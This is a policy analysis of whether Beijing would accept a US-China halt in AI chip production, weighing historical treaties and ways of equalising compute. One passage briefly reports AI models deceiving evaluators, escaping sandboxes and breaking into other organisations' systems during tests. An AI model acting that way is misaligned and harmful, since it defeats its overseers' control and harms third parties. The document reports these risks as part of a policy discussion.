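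Bessent's reason is a prediction about Beijing, just as Ma's suspicion is a prediction about American companies. The Center for American Progress notes that an optimist could take Bessent at his word, in which case Chinese cooperation might change his answer. Trump's reason would still apply if China cooperated, because he wants to keep the lead and thinks slowing down threatens it. A production halt probably would not threaten the lead, because it would preserve the American advantage in chips. But if forecasts of a widening gap are right, a halt would deny the United States several years of further gains, as well as revenue. Washington could therefore have its own reasons to refuse a halt, even though Chinese analysts would describe it as an American trick.

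Offsets would be even harder, since anything that made the frozen ratio more acceptable to China would shrink the American lead. Amodei wants to slow down, but he says that part of doing so is "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Trump also seemed to rule out sharing technology, saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent repeated on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times).

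Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough to change these attitudes. She argues that Americans who fear losing to China look at its engineers, electricity, data, AI product sales and the popularity of its freely downloadable models, as well as the quality of the best models. Someone reassured about one of these can always worry about another. Qian thinks most of them matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the supply of advanced chips and memory limits its AI, and extra power cannot replace them.

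A production halt would strengthen her point about electricity, because neither side would have new accelerators to plug in. It would weaken her point about talent, because progress would depend more on researchers finding better methods, and retention still favours the United States. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

Qian bases her account of the mood in Washington on her conversations there and on the direction of policy, but some evidence contradicts the strong version of it. Chan believes that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve AI talks with China. A comfortable lead may therefore make Washington more willing to talk, even if it has not yet made anyone in office willing to give up some of that lead.

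### From resentment to refusal

Most Chinese complaints about chips concern how Washington has acted. Guo objects that the controls reach into other countries' trade, and his colleague Mao Ning objected on 12 November to "discriminatory lists" (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)). A halt that China had negotiated, and that closed Nvidia's production lines along with Huawei's, would be neither unilateral nor discriminatory in form. The complaint about the result, an unequal stock of chips, would remain, but Chinese officials have voiced it only in general terms such as Wang's "absolute advantage".

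The United States has already tried to use controls to hold China at a fixed level of technology, an approach that the research firm Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place." Beijing responded by putting more money and political effort into its own fabs, and state media now present this as a victory. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, says the controls failed to stop China's AI and sped up the rise of competing products such as Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing's response suggests that it will work around a freeze that others impose on it. This is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a freeze that also binds the United States, because American companies kept adding chips after 2022 and China could avoid falling further behind only by making more.

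Whether Beijing would give up that effort depends largely on how much it fears AI itself, and the evidence on that conflicts. China's cybersecurity standards committee has published a safety framework that lists models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and escaping from test environments as risks. On 1 September the cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. The Center for American Progress suggests a self-interested motive. A rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from a rushed American laboratory than from a Chinese one. If so, a halt would also benefit China by slowing the laboratories Beijing trusts least, which comparisons of chip stocks don't measure.

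In Shanghai, by contrast, people close to the regulators described "safety" to Graylin and colleagues mainly as control of information. Loss of control of AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin concluded that proposals built on scenarios of runaway AI were unlikely to gain support in Beijing, and that cooperation against hackers and makers of biological weapons had better prospects.

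The two pictures may be less contradictory than they look. Those conversations took place in mid-July. Later that month, American companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the regulator's warning about sandboxes came a few weeks after that. Chinese concern may have grown over the summer, but the safety framework is only guidance and does not limit how much compute a Chinese company may use. Officials who name a risk in guidance may still be unwilling to close a factory over it.

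On this evidence, Beijing would probably refuse a production halt if Washington offered one now without concessions, more because of its fabs than because of the ratio of existing chips. The H200 episode is stronger evidence for this than anything officials have said. It is much less clear that Beijing would refuse no matter what Washington offered in return. In Geneva in 2024 it made the removal of export controls a condition for progress on AI safety, but in 2026 it began talks without receiving a concession. It has been less flexible on nuclear weapons, declining to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than America's.

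Chinese participants in Shanghai were willing to cooperate, but they also doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. A fairer division of chips would not remove that doubt. Under a production halt, China would have to rely on the US promise while its own chip industry stood idle.

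## Historical cases: treaties that fixed an unequal balance

Weaker states have responded to unequal limits in different ways. Japan signed a treaty in 1922 that kept its battle fleet smaller than those of the United States and Britain, then abandoned it in the 1930s. Pakistan has spent years blocking talks on banning the production of material for nuclear bombs. China refuses to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia, which each have more than eight times as many. It joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but only after rich countries had agreed to pay poorer ones to comply.

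### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers on which naval power then depended. Japan wanted a fleet of eight modern ships of each type. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed stopping most of this construction and fixing the three fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, with Japan's the smallest. France and Italy also signed the resulting treaty and accepted even lower limits.

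The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), named the capital ships each country could keep and required the three largest navies to dispose of the rest.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Their tonnage | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
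| Tonnage after permitted new ships | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Long-term limit | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

Japan's tonnage limit was 60 per cent of the American one, but until replacement began its fleet had only 57 per cent of the American tonnage and 54 per cent of the British. The treaty also halted production. With a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start building a capital ship for ten years, and after that a country could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. In 1930 a second treaty extended the ban on starting replacements to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

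Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which they thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that crossed the Pacific to attack. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60 per cent. He did not believe Japan could win a building race against American industry, so he preferred a fixed inequality to the larger one he expected without a treaty. Beijing faces the same choice with chips, between a fixed gap and a race that could widen it.

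Japan also received an offset, a concession meant to make an unequal limit acceptable to the disadvantaged side. Under Article XIX, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, or to enlarge the repair facilities already there. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes this pledge as Japan's return for accepting a smaller fleet. Hawaii was exempt, and Singapore was too because the British promise applied only east of the 110th meridian. But the pledge covered Guam and the Philippines, so an American fleet in Japanese waters would have had to fight thousands of miles from a major dockyard. Japan accepted the same restriction on Taiwan, the Ryukyus and several smaller island groups, though not on its main islands.

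The bargain held as long as its supporters controlled the Japanese navy. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the treaty, came to lead the Fleet Faction, which wanted parity with the United States, and by the 1930s his side had prevailed. Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty and its restrictions on Pacific bases expired at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new naval treaty in March 1936 without Japan.

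It is hard to say how much the ratio contributed to Japan's withdrawal from the treaty. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, so its government might have abandoned an equal treaty too. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers instead.

The 1922 offset limited what the larger fleet could do without changing the ratio. A cap on training runs, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would do something similar for chips. But China would start from a much weaker position than Japan did. Japan's fleet was more than half the size of the American one and had a chance of winning near home. China has perhaps a tenth of America's compute, and American data centres are no less useful for being far away.

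### The proposed ban on producing bomb material

The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Most versions would leave existing stocks alone, which makes the treaty the closest parallel to a halt in chip production. Governments would negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that decides by consensus. The usual basis for talks is the 1995 Shannon mandate, which calls for a verifiable and non-discriminatory ban on production and leaves open whether negotiators may also deal with existing stocks.

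Pakistan has made the lock-in argument about uranium and plutonium. In June 2014 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, said his country opposed a treaty that covered only future production because of the "asymmetry of stocks in our region", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). He meant that India had more. Another Pakistani diplomat, Raza Bashir Tarar, told a UN committee that such a treaty would permanently freeze a strategic disadvantage, the newspaper Dawn reported.

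The size of India's advantage depends on what one counts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170 at the start of 2025, which is nearly equal. But India also has plutonium from its power reactors that international inspectors do not monitor, and Pakistan regards it as potential bomb material. In one UN statement in 2025, Pakistan described the stocks that the treaty would leave out as "thousands of tons", and in another as several tonnes, enough for thousands of new weapons. Negotiators of a chip halt would have a similar problem counting rented and smuggled accelerators.

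Akram's second complaint was that the United States and the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, had waived decades-old sanctions on India but kept them on Pakistan. India could therefore import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. Pakistan received no offset, and the closest it came to a concession was the ambiguity of the Shannon mandate, which would have let it raise the issue of stocks once talks began, with no assurance that the issue would be resolved. In 2025 Pakistan declared that the mandate had outlived its usefulness.

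As a result, the treaty has been deadlocked for three decades. In 2009 the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiating the treaty, but the negotiations never started. Pakistan still votes against a reference to that programme in the General Assembly's annual resolution on the Conference. India says it supports talks under the Shannon mandate, most recently in its Permanent Mission's *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026* (2026). According to Dawn, Akram denied that Pakistan was solely to blame, pointing out that the Conference has no consensus on nuclear disarmament or its other subjects either.

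That defence has some force, because other states can support the treaty at little risk to themselves while Pakistan blocks it. China, for example, endorses a cut-off treaty but insists that the Conference is the only appropriate place to negotiate one, which leaves Pakistan with a veto. In April 2026 France called on the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss a moratorium on production among themselves, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). A moratorium would bypass Pakistan, but China, whose arsenal is growing, would have to decide whether to join. The five governments met in October and have published nothing about what they discussed.

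One of Pakistan's arguments would not apply to chips. Pakistan says the treaty's main advocates are states for which a cut-off would be a "cost-free endeavour", because they already have all the material they need. American companies do not have all the chips they want, and they would lose far more revenue than Huawei would, so a Chinese diplomat could not easily claim that a production halt would be cost-free for the side proposing it.

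### China's refusal to negotiate nuclear limits

SIPRI estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The American advantage over China is about 8 to 1, close to the lower estimates of its advantage in compute. Washington has tried since 2020 to bring China into three-way talks on limits, and Beijing has declined.

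China explains its reasons most fully in a State Council Information Office white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should first make deep, verifiable, irreversible and legally binding cuts, and that all nuclear powers should join the negotiations later, "when conditions are ripe". It also says that it keeps its own forces at the minimum national security requires and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it does not accept that it is part of an arms race.

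Chinese officials use a shorter version of this argument in public. In February 2026, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals was about to expire, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the three countries' nuclear capabilities were on completely different scales and that asking China to join was "neither fair nor reasonable" at this stage (Zhang, 2026). In October his colleague Mao Ning added that it was not possible either (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026). According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), the Chinese embassy in Washington had been more flexible a day earlier, saying that consultations on arms control were possible if the United States created the conditions, in particular by respecting China's key interests.

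The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes the argument about scale as a formula that Beijing has long used to justify avoiding substantive arms control. But Britain and France also resist joining wider talks, mainly because their arsenals are smaller, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Since these close American allies make the same case as China, the argument need not be a pretext.

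Beijing may have refused because it objects to any unequal limit, in which case it would object to a halt in chip production too. Or it may have refused because it is catching up and does not want to stop. China had roughly 410 warheads in 2023, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. If the American total stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. In chips, the gap seems more likely to widen over the next few years, so if Beijing refused because it was catching up, it would have less reason to refuse a chip halt.

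Donald Trump told Fox News on 19 November that China had responded to his requests by offering to stop building if he would cut 2,000 American warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He said this would be hard for him to do. It was an offhand remark, and no Chinese official has confirmed the offer. If his account is accurate, China would accept much less than parity, because a cut of 2,000 from SIPRI's total would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China.

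Later that day he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits. In his published remarks, Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two countries must first make deep cuts. He might have softened his position, or he might have seen no need to repeat the condition when nobody had asked him to accept a limit.

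China has also signed one treaty that would freeze an unequal stock of knowledge, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Every country would keep what it had learned from past explosions, and the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests while China had carried out about 45. China signed on the first day, after finishing a last series of tests that summer. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and Washington accuses China of a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, although Beijing says it has always kept to its moratorium. Still, Beijing was willing to sign once it considered its knowledge sufficient. A halt to chip production would come before Chinese chipmakers had reached that point.

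### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. Refrigerators used CFCs, and most households in China and India still had no refrigerator, so freezing every country's use at its current level would have preserved a large inequality in living standards. The protocol therefore gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply.

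China and India still stayed out. They wanted technology and money to replace the chemicals, and Western companies owned most of the substitutes. In London in June 1990, the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) attributes the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. By the late 1990s the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in over 100 countries, with China the largest recipient.

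The order of the cuts also suited the poorer countries. Reported consumption of these chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, fell by about three-quarters between 1986 and 1995, before developing countries even had to freeze their own consumption. China asks for a similar order in nuclear arms control, with the largest holders reducing first and others joining later.

The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries worked less smoothly than its reputation suggests. In 1992 many countries had failed to pay their contributions, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India had expected about $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. China, India and eight other countries issued a joint declaration about the fund in 1993. The agreement survived, perhaps partly because the parties also restricted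 trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, which would have made leaving expensive.

Copying this for chips would be difficult. The fund paid for a substitute that cooled a refrigerator about as well as the old chemical did, but AI accelerators have no comparable substitute. Western chemical companies could also make money from the transition, whereas Nvidia would lose most of its business. The Chinese market for AI chips in 2030 alone would also be worth more than 150 times what the fund had allocated by the late 1990s, if Morgan Stanley's forecast is right.

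### How closely chips resemble these cases

These four cases were chosen because each resembles a production halt in some way, so they cannot show how often weaker states accept unequal limits. A different selection would give a different impression. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, is also unequal, and nearly every state has signed it. The cases also cannot isolate a cause, since the Montreal Protocol combined money, delay, trade restrictions, a common danger and available substitutes. The historical record also omits treaties that nobody proposed because the weaker side was sure to refuse. The comparison is still useful for seeing where the chip case is easier or harder than its precedents.

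| Case | Visibility to rivals | Lifespan of the item | Did the weaker side expect to catch up? | Did both fear the same harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | High | 20 years | Not when it signed | Partly (the cost of a race) |
| Bomb material | Plants visible, stocks hidden | Thousands of years | It hoped at least to keep pace | No |
| Nuclear warheads | Launchers partly, warheads hidden | Decades | It is narrowing the gap | In public statements |
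| Ozone | Factories visible, gases easy to smuggle | Years | It wanted to expand its use | Yes |
| AI chips | Fabs visible, chips easy to hide | A few years | Yes, but perhaps not soon | Unclear |

The naval treaty had no inspectors because nobody could build a battleship in secret. Each country told the others which ships it was replacing, when it laid each keel and how large the ship would be. A leading-edge fab is about as conspicuous as a shipyard. Installed accelerators, like plutonium, are easier to hide, since a few thousand fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors could therefore confirm that production had stopped more easily than they could measure how unequal the remaining stocks were. Any offset that depended on the exact ratio would rely on the less reliable measurement.

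Lock-in is a smaller problem for chips than for bomb material because chips wear out much faster. Weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, so Pakistan has reason to speak of a permanent disadvantage. If accelerators last about five years, almost none of today's stock would be working after ten, and the ratio between the two countries' chips would hardly matter. The difference between their factories would remain. The naval treaty's ten-year building halt lasted half the life of a battleship, and the equivalent for chips would be two or three years. MIRI envisages an agreement lasting decades, which has no counterpart in the naval case unless the parties allowed replacements.

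Whether the weaker side expects the gap to grow or shrink fits fairly well with whether it accepts limits. Katō Tomosaburō thought Japan would fall further behind without a treaty, and he signed. China is adding nuclear warheads quickly and refuses to stop. On chips, forecasts point towards a widening gap for some years, but Chinese officials and Huawei's managers talk as though they will close it. Japan's later withdrawal suggests that such expectations can change while a treaty is in force, so even if a pessimistic Chinese government signed a halt, a more confident successor might withdraw.

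A common danger helped in Montreal because the chemicals did the same harm whoever released them. It also gave the poorer countries leverage, since growth in Chinese and Indian use could have cancelled the rich countries' cuts. In a chip halt, China's leverage would come more from its agreement than from its output. Its fabs add only a few per cent of what Nvidia adds, but American politicians say that they cannot slow down unless China does. It is doubtful that a common fear of AI would be enough without compensation. In Shenzhen the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "must never be fought", but they agreed on no limit to nuclear weapons.

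## Proposals to equalise the chips

If a shared fear of AI does not persuade Beijing to sign a production halt, the most direct concession would be to change the ratio of American to Chinese compute before freezing it. Negotiators could move American chips to China, let only China keep making chips, switch off American chips, or allow both countries equal additions. Suppose again that the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 1. The table shows how many units each method would take.

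| Method | To reach 5 to 1 | To reach 2 to 1 | To reach parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move US chips to China | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| New chips for China alone | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Idle US chips | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal new chips for each side | 1.25 each | 8 each | impossible |

Moving chips takes the fewest units because each one reduces the US stock and adds to China's. If the United States hands over x units, the ratio becomes (10 − x) ÷ (1 + x), which equals 2 when x is about 2.7. Adding 5 units to each side would leave 15 units against 6, or 2.5 to 1. Equal additions could never produce parity, because the difference would stay at 9 units.

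A ratio of 2 to 1 would be slightly worse for China than the 5 to 3 that Japan accepted for battleships in 1922. A ratio of 5 to 1 would be about what China offered to accept for nuclear warheads, if Trump's account is accurate.

The share of its stock that the United States would have to move to China to reach 2 to 1 depends only slightly on the starting ratio. It would be a quarter if the ratio today is 8 to 1, and 30 per cent if it is 20 to 1. Negotiators could also combine transfers with new Chinese production. If the United States moved 1 unit, China would need to make only 2.5 new ones to reach 2 to 1.

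IFP counted chips equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s inside China. If that is one unit, the American stock is about 36 million H100 equivalents.

### Moving American chips

Reaching a ratio of 2 to 1 would mean moving about 9.6 million H100 equivalents. An H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, cost around $27,000 in January 2026, according to Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*. At that price the chips would be worth about $260 billion. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so the same compute would cost roughly $100 billion in Blackwells. Both figures are probably too low for a halt, because owners could not replace the chips they gave up and the remaining chips would become more valuable.

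Private companies own most of these chips, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Washington could instead let Chinese companies buy the chips. At the start of 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. In a sale, China would pay for the chips, and the US would make its concession by allowing the purchase and giving up the capacity.

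Inspectors could verify a transfer fairly easily by counting the chips when they left one country and again when they arrived in the other. Most of the difficulties would involve law, commerce and sovereignty, starting with the companies that had built their businesses on the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out these problems and examines only whether each method is technically feasible.

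The United States could not expect to get back any chips it gave China. It could deliver them in yearly instalments and stop if China cheated, although the chips in later instalments would be older. The chips would wear out within several years, so China would benefit from them only temporarily.

One small transfer would take no chips from American data centres. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. They are about 0.17 units, and admitting them would lower the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 8.6 to 1. The delay is weak evidence that Beijing would refuse a transfer under a treaty, because during a halt Huawei would have no new chips to sell and Beijing would no longer have a domestic market to protect.

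### Production for China alone

China would need new chips equal to about 14 million H100s to narrow the American lead to 2 to 1 if the American stock stayed the same. Who would pay for the chips and how long it would take would depend on whose factories made them.

Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026. At that rate, TSMC could make 14 million in seven or eight months, given enough memory. Chinese buyers would pay for the chips, Nvidia and TSMC would keep some business, and inspectors would work in Taiwan, where Washington trusts them more. This version would give Chinese companies the access to TSMC they want, but it would close China's own fabs, which seem to matter more to Beijing than the ratio.

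Chinese factories would take years to equalise the chips. Carnegie Endowment researchers argue that the number of chips China can amass matters far more than which chip models it can buy, and the number it can make is still small. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even if Huawei's yearly output rose to 15 million H100 equivalents by 2030, which is fairly optimistic, its total would pass 14 million only in the second half of that year. By then most of today's American chips would be at least four years old. Once those chips began to fail in large numbers, China could overtake the United States, so Washington would insist on a cap on China's total as well as a date for stopping production.

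Verification would also be harder than in a complete halt. Inspectors can see whether a closed fab is idle, but here they would have to count SMIC's output and follow it to data centres. American companies would bear most of the cost, as Nvidia would lose over $200 billion a year in sales while Huawei kept working. An American president would find that very hard to defend at home.

The weakest point of letting only China produce chips is that the policy would be hard to reverse. China could be ordered to stop at any time, but the factories, trained engineers and better yields would remain. The policy would deliberately create the risk that Scher and colleagues want to avoid by restricting sales of chipmaking machines.

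### Idling American chips

American owners would have to switch off 8 of their 10 units to reach a 2 to 1 ratio by idling alone. The idled hardware would cost about $290 billion to buy at Blackwell prices, and it would keep ageing while earning nothing. The companies would bear this loss unless the government compensated them.

A fivefold cut would affect model development less than it might seem to. At the rate of progress IFP uses for periods when compute is growing, it would set development back about seven and a half months. If a halt left better methods as the only source of progress, and they brought a threefold gain each year, making up the loss would take about a year and a half.

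Customers would notice the cut much more, since companies could run only a fifth as many copies of their models. OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a company like it could idle research chips first. But a cut of four-fifths would probably still affect paying customers.

A data centre that has stopped drawing power is easy to recognise. Satellites can see the power and heat signatures of gigawatt sites, and inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on racks, as nuclear inspectors do with stored material. A partial shutdown would be harder to check, because a site running at a fifth of its capacity could briefly run faster.

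Idled American chips might be switched back on within days, so idling them would narrow the gap in the computing power the two countries use during the agreement but hardly change what either could use after leaving it. China would therefore have good reason to value idling less than a transfer of chips. American owners could instead dismantle or destroy the chips. This would make the concession permanent but waste hardware that China would rather have.

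### Equal additions

Equal additions are the easiest of the four proposals to describe as fair. Each side would pay for its own chips, both industries would keep producing, and the same monitors could count the output of both. But 5 new units for each side would raise the combined stock from 11 units to 21, so the agreement would limit growth in the stock rather than halt production.

Giving both countries the same allowance would also not mean that they add chips at the same rate. Five units come to about 18 million H100 equivalents, which Nvidia would supply in nine or ten months at its 2026 rate. All Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million in 2026. Unless China could order from TSMC or buy from Nvidia, the United States would use up its allowance in the first year, while China would take years to use its own. In the meantime, the ratio of US to Chinese chips would be worse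 for China than at the start.

A matching rule would avoid this by letting the United States add only as much as China had added. At China's 2026 rate, three years of matched additions would bring the ratio from 10:1 down to about 5.7:1. American additions would fall to about a twentieth of Nvidia's present output, which would be close to a halt. Chinese fabs would have a strong incentive to speed up, since their output would determine how fast both countries could add chips. Washington would then have a motive to slow them by tightening its controls on the machines that SMIC buys. An agreement would have to freeze those controls too, or each new restriction would look like cheating.

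### If the agreement collapsed

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, says the risk that a deal breaks down is bigger and more underrated than the risk of secret projects. It is about a slowdown in which compute keeps growing, but the point applies at least as much to a frozen stock of chips. For each method, the table shows how long each country would need to complete a forbidden training run of 10^27 FLOP, if 10 units were a million chips.

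| Before the collapse | US units | Chinese units | US run (days) | Chinese run (days) | US margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1 | 29 | 290 | 260 |
| 2.7 units moved to China | 7.3 | 3.7 | 40 | 79 | 40 |
| 4 new units for China | 10 | 5 | 29 | 58 | 29 |
| 8 US units idled, then restarted | 10 | 1 | 29 | 290 | 260 |
| 5 new units for each | 15 | 6 | 19 | 48 | 29 |

Three of the methods shrink the American margin from more than eight months to about a month. Washington would lose most of the time it now has to notice a Chinese breakout and respond. China would be safer from an American breakout, since it could finish a similar run about a month later instead of most of a year.

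In the table, moving chips lengthens the quickest possible breakout from 29 days to 40, whereas equal additions shorten it to 19. People who want a halt because they fear the AI itself, whoever builds it, should therefore prefer transferring chips to producing new ones, even where the two give a similar ratio.

Plan A is meant to limit the damage by making the additions reversible. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the chips the other had added since signing, because those chips would either have kill switches controlled by the rival or sit in new data centres in third countries. In the example from *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, where either could lose its chips without starting a world war. According to the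 same summary, about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one.

But if the new offset chips were destroyed when the agreement collapsed, the ratio would return to 10 to 1, and China would lose its gains just when it needed them most. China would have a strong reason to keep the agreement, but no insurance against an American exit. Beijing might also reject the switches. Its officials were already raising security concerns about Nvidia's chips in August 2025, and a switch under American control would be far more serious.

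### The ratios Washington has discussed

American policymakers have argued over numerical ratios since 2025, always to decide how many chips to sell to China. John Moolenaar proposed the strictest ratio in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 25 August 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His proposal would limit China's aggregate computing power to 10 per cent of America's, counting both Chinese production and chips sold into China. American companies could sell China only chips marginally better than the best it makes in commercial quantities, and officials could refuse a licence because of how much the chips would add to China's total.

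A production halt with the US ahead 10 to 1 would meet that limit exactly, but Moolenaar would probably dislike it because it would stop the gap from growing. His letter also calls for "an overwhelming and ever-widening gap", so the 10 per cent is a ceiling. The letter's definition of China's total doesn't mention smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. The letter covers remote access separately, proposing to allow it up to the same technical threshold but bar military users and frontier training.

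Phillips-Robins and Tan would manage the ratio directly and let it fall a little, to around 8 or 9 to 1. They would cap the quantity of exports and allow only chips that perform no better than the best chip China makes in volume, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without letting Chinese developers benefit from American progress in chip design. The H200 exceeds that performance limit, with about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. On the 10-to-1 scale, their target would give China between 0.1 and 0.25 extra units, a range that includes the H200s in Hong Kong.

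They expect errors in estimating China's stock and think the government should decide which kind of error it would rather risk. An official who mainly fears underestimating Chinese progress would pick a higher ratio, and one who mainly fears losing sales would accept a lower one. A mistake would be harder to correct under a halt. An exporter can sell fewer chips the next year, but if too many chips had been transferred under a treaty, they would be hard to recover.

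The January 2026 rule was the most generous, letting exporters ship China up to half as many H200s as they sold to American customers. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that this would allow about two million chips, as much compute as a typical leading American AI company then owned. If the American stock were frozen, two million H200s would lower the ratio from 10:1 to about 6.4:1. But the American stock was growing quickly, so the effect would have been smaller.

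Phillips-Robins and Tan worried more about what would happen if Washington applied the 50 per cent quota to later and more powerful chips. If the United States had 10 units to China's 1, then added 10 while China bought 5, the ratio would fall to 3.3 to 1 in a single round. Further rounds would move it towards 2 to 1, even if China made no chips of its own. No American official seems to have intended that, but a quota on sales can equalise stocks much faster than it appears to.

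Little of this happened. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet firms obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would pay for at most 90,000 chips.

All three policies regulate new sales, so none could work under a halt without changes. Trump's own idea also depends on continued production. He suggested to Fox News in November that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If production stopped, no better chips would replace them, and Washington would have to give up chips that US companies still wanted.

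Any offer would have to give China at least what it could expect without an agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington takes a transactional approach, sending Chinese demand for remote access to American cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5:1 or 3:1, depending on how well Chinese fabs do. Strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, the gap would be 17:1 if Chinese production is weak or 5:1 if it is strong.

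An offer of 5 to 1 would give China now what it might get by 2030 if its fabs did well, so Beijing could turn it down if it were confident in them. An offer of 2 to 1 would be better for China than any outcome in Rhodium's scenarios, but it goes far beyond anything American policymakers have proposed. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios is most likely, which would leave both governments unsure what they would be giving up in a deal.

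### A cap without shares

No published proposal for a pause seems to specify what share of the world's chips the United States and China should each have. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes production limits, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas, but neither proposal sets the two countries' shares.

The proposal by Albert Wenger, an American venture investor, comes closest to dividing growth in data centre capacity between the two countries. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before the September summit, he proposes that the United States and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. He argues that self-improving AI would need massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Inspectors would check declared sites, account for processors and memory, and make short-notice visits, as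 they do under the nuclear treaties.

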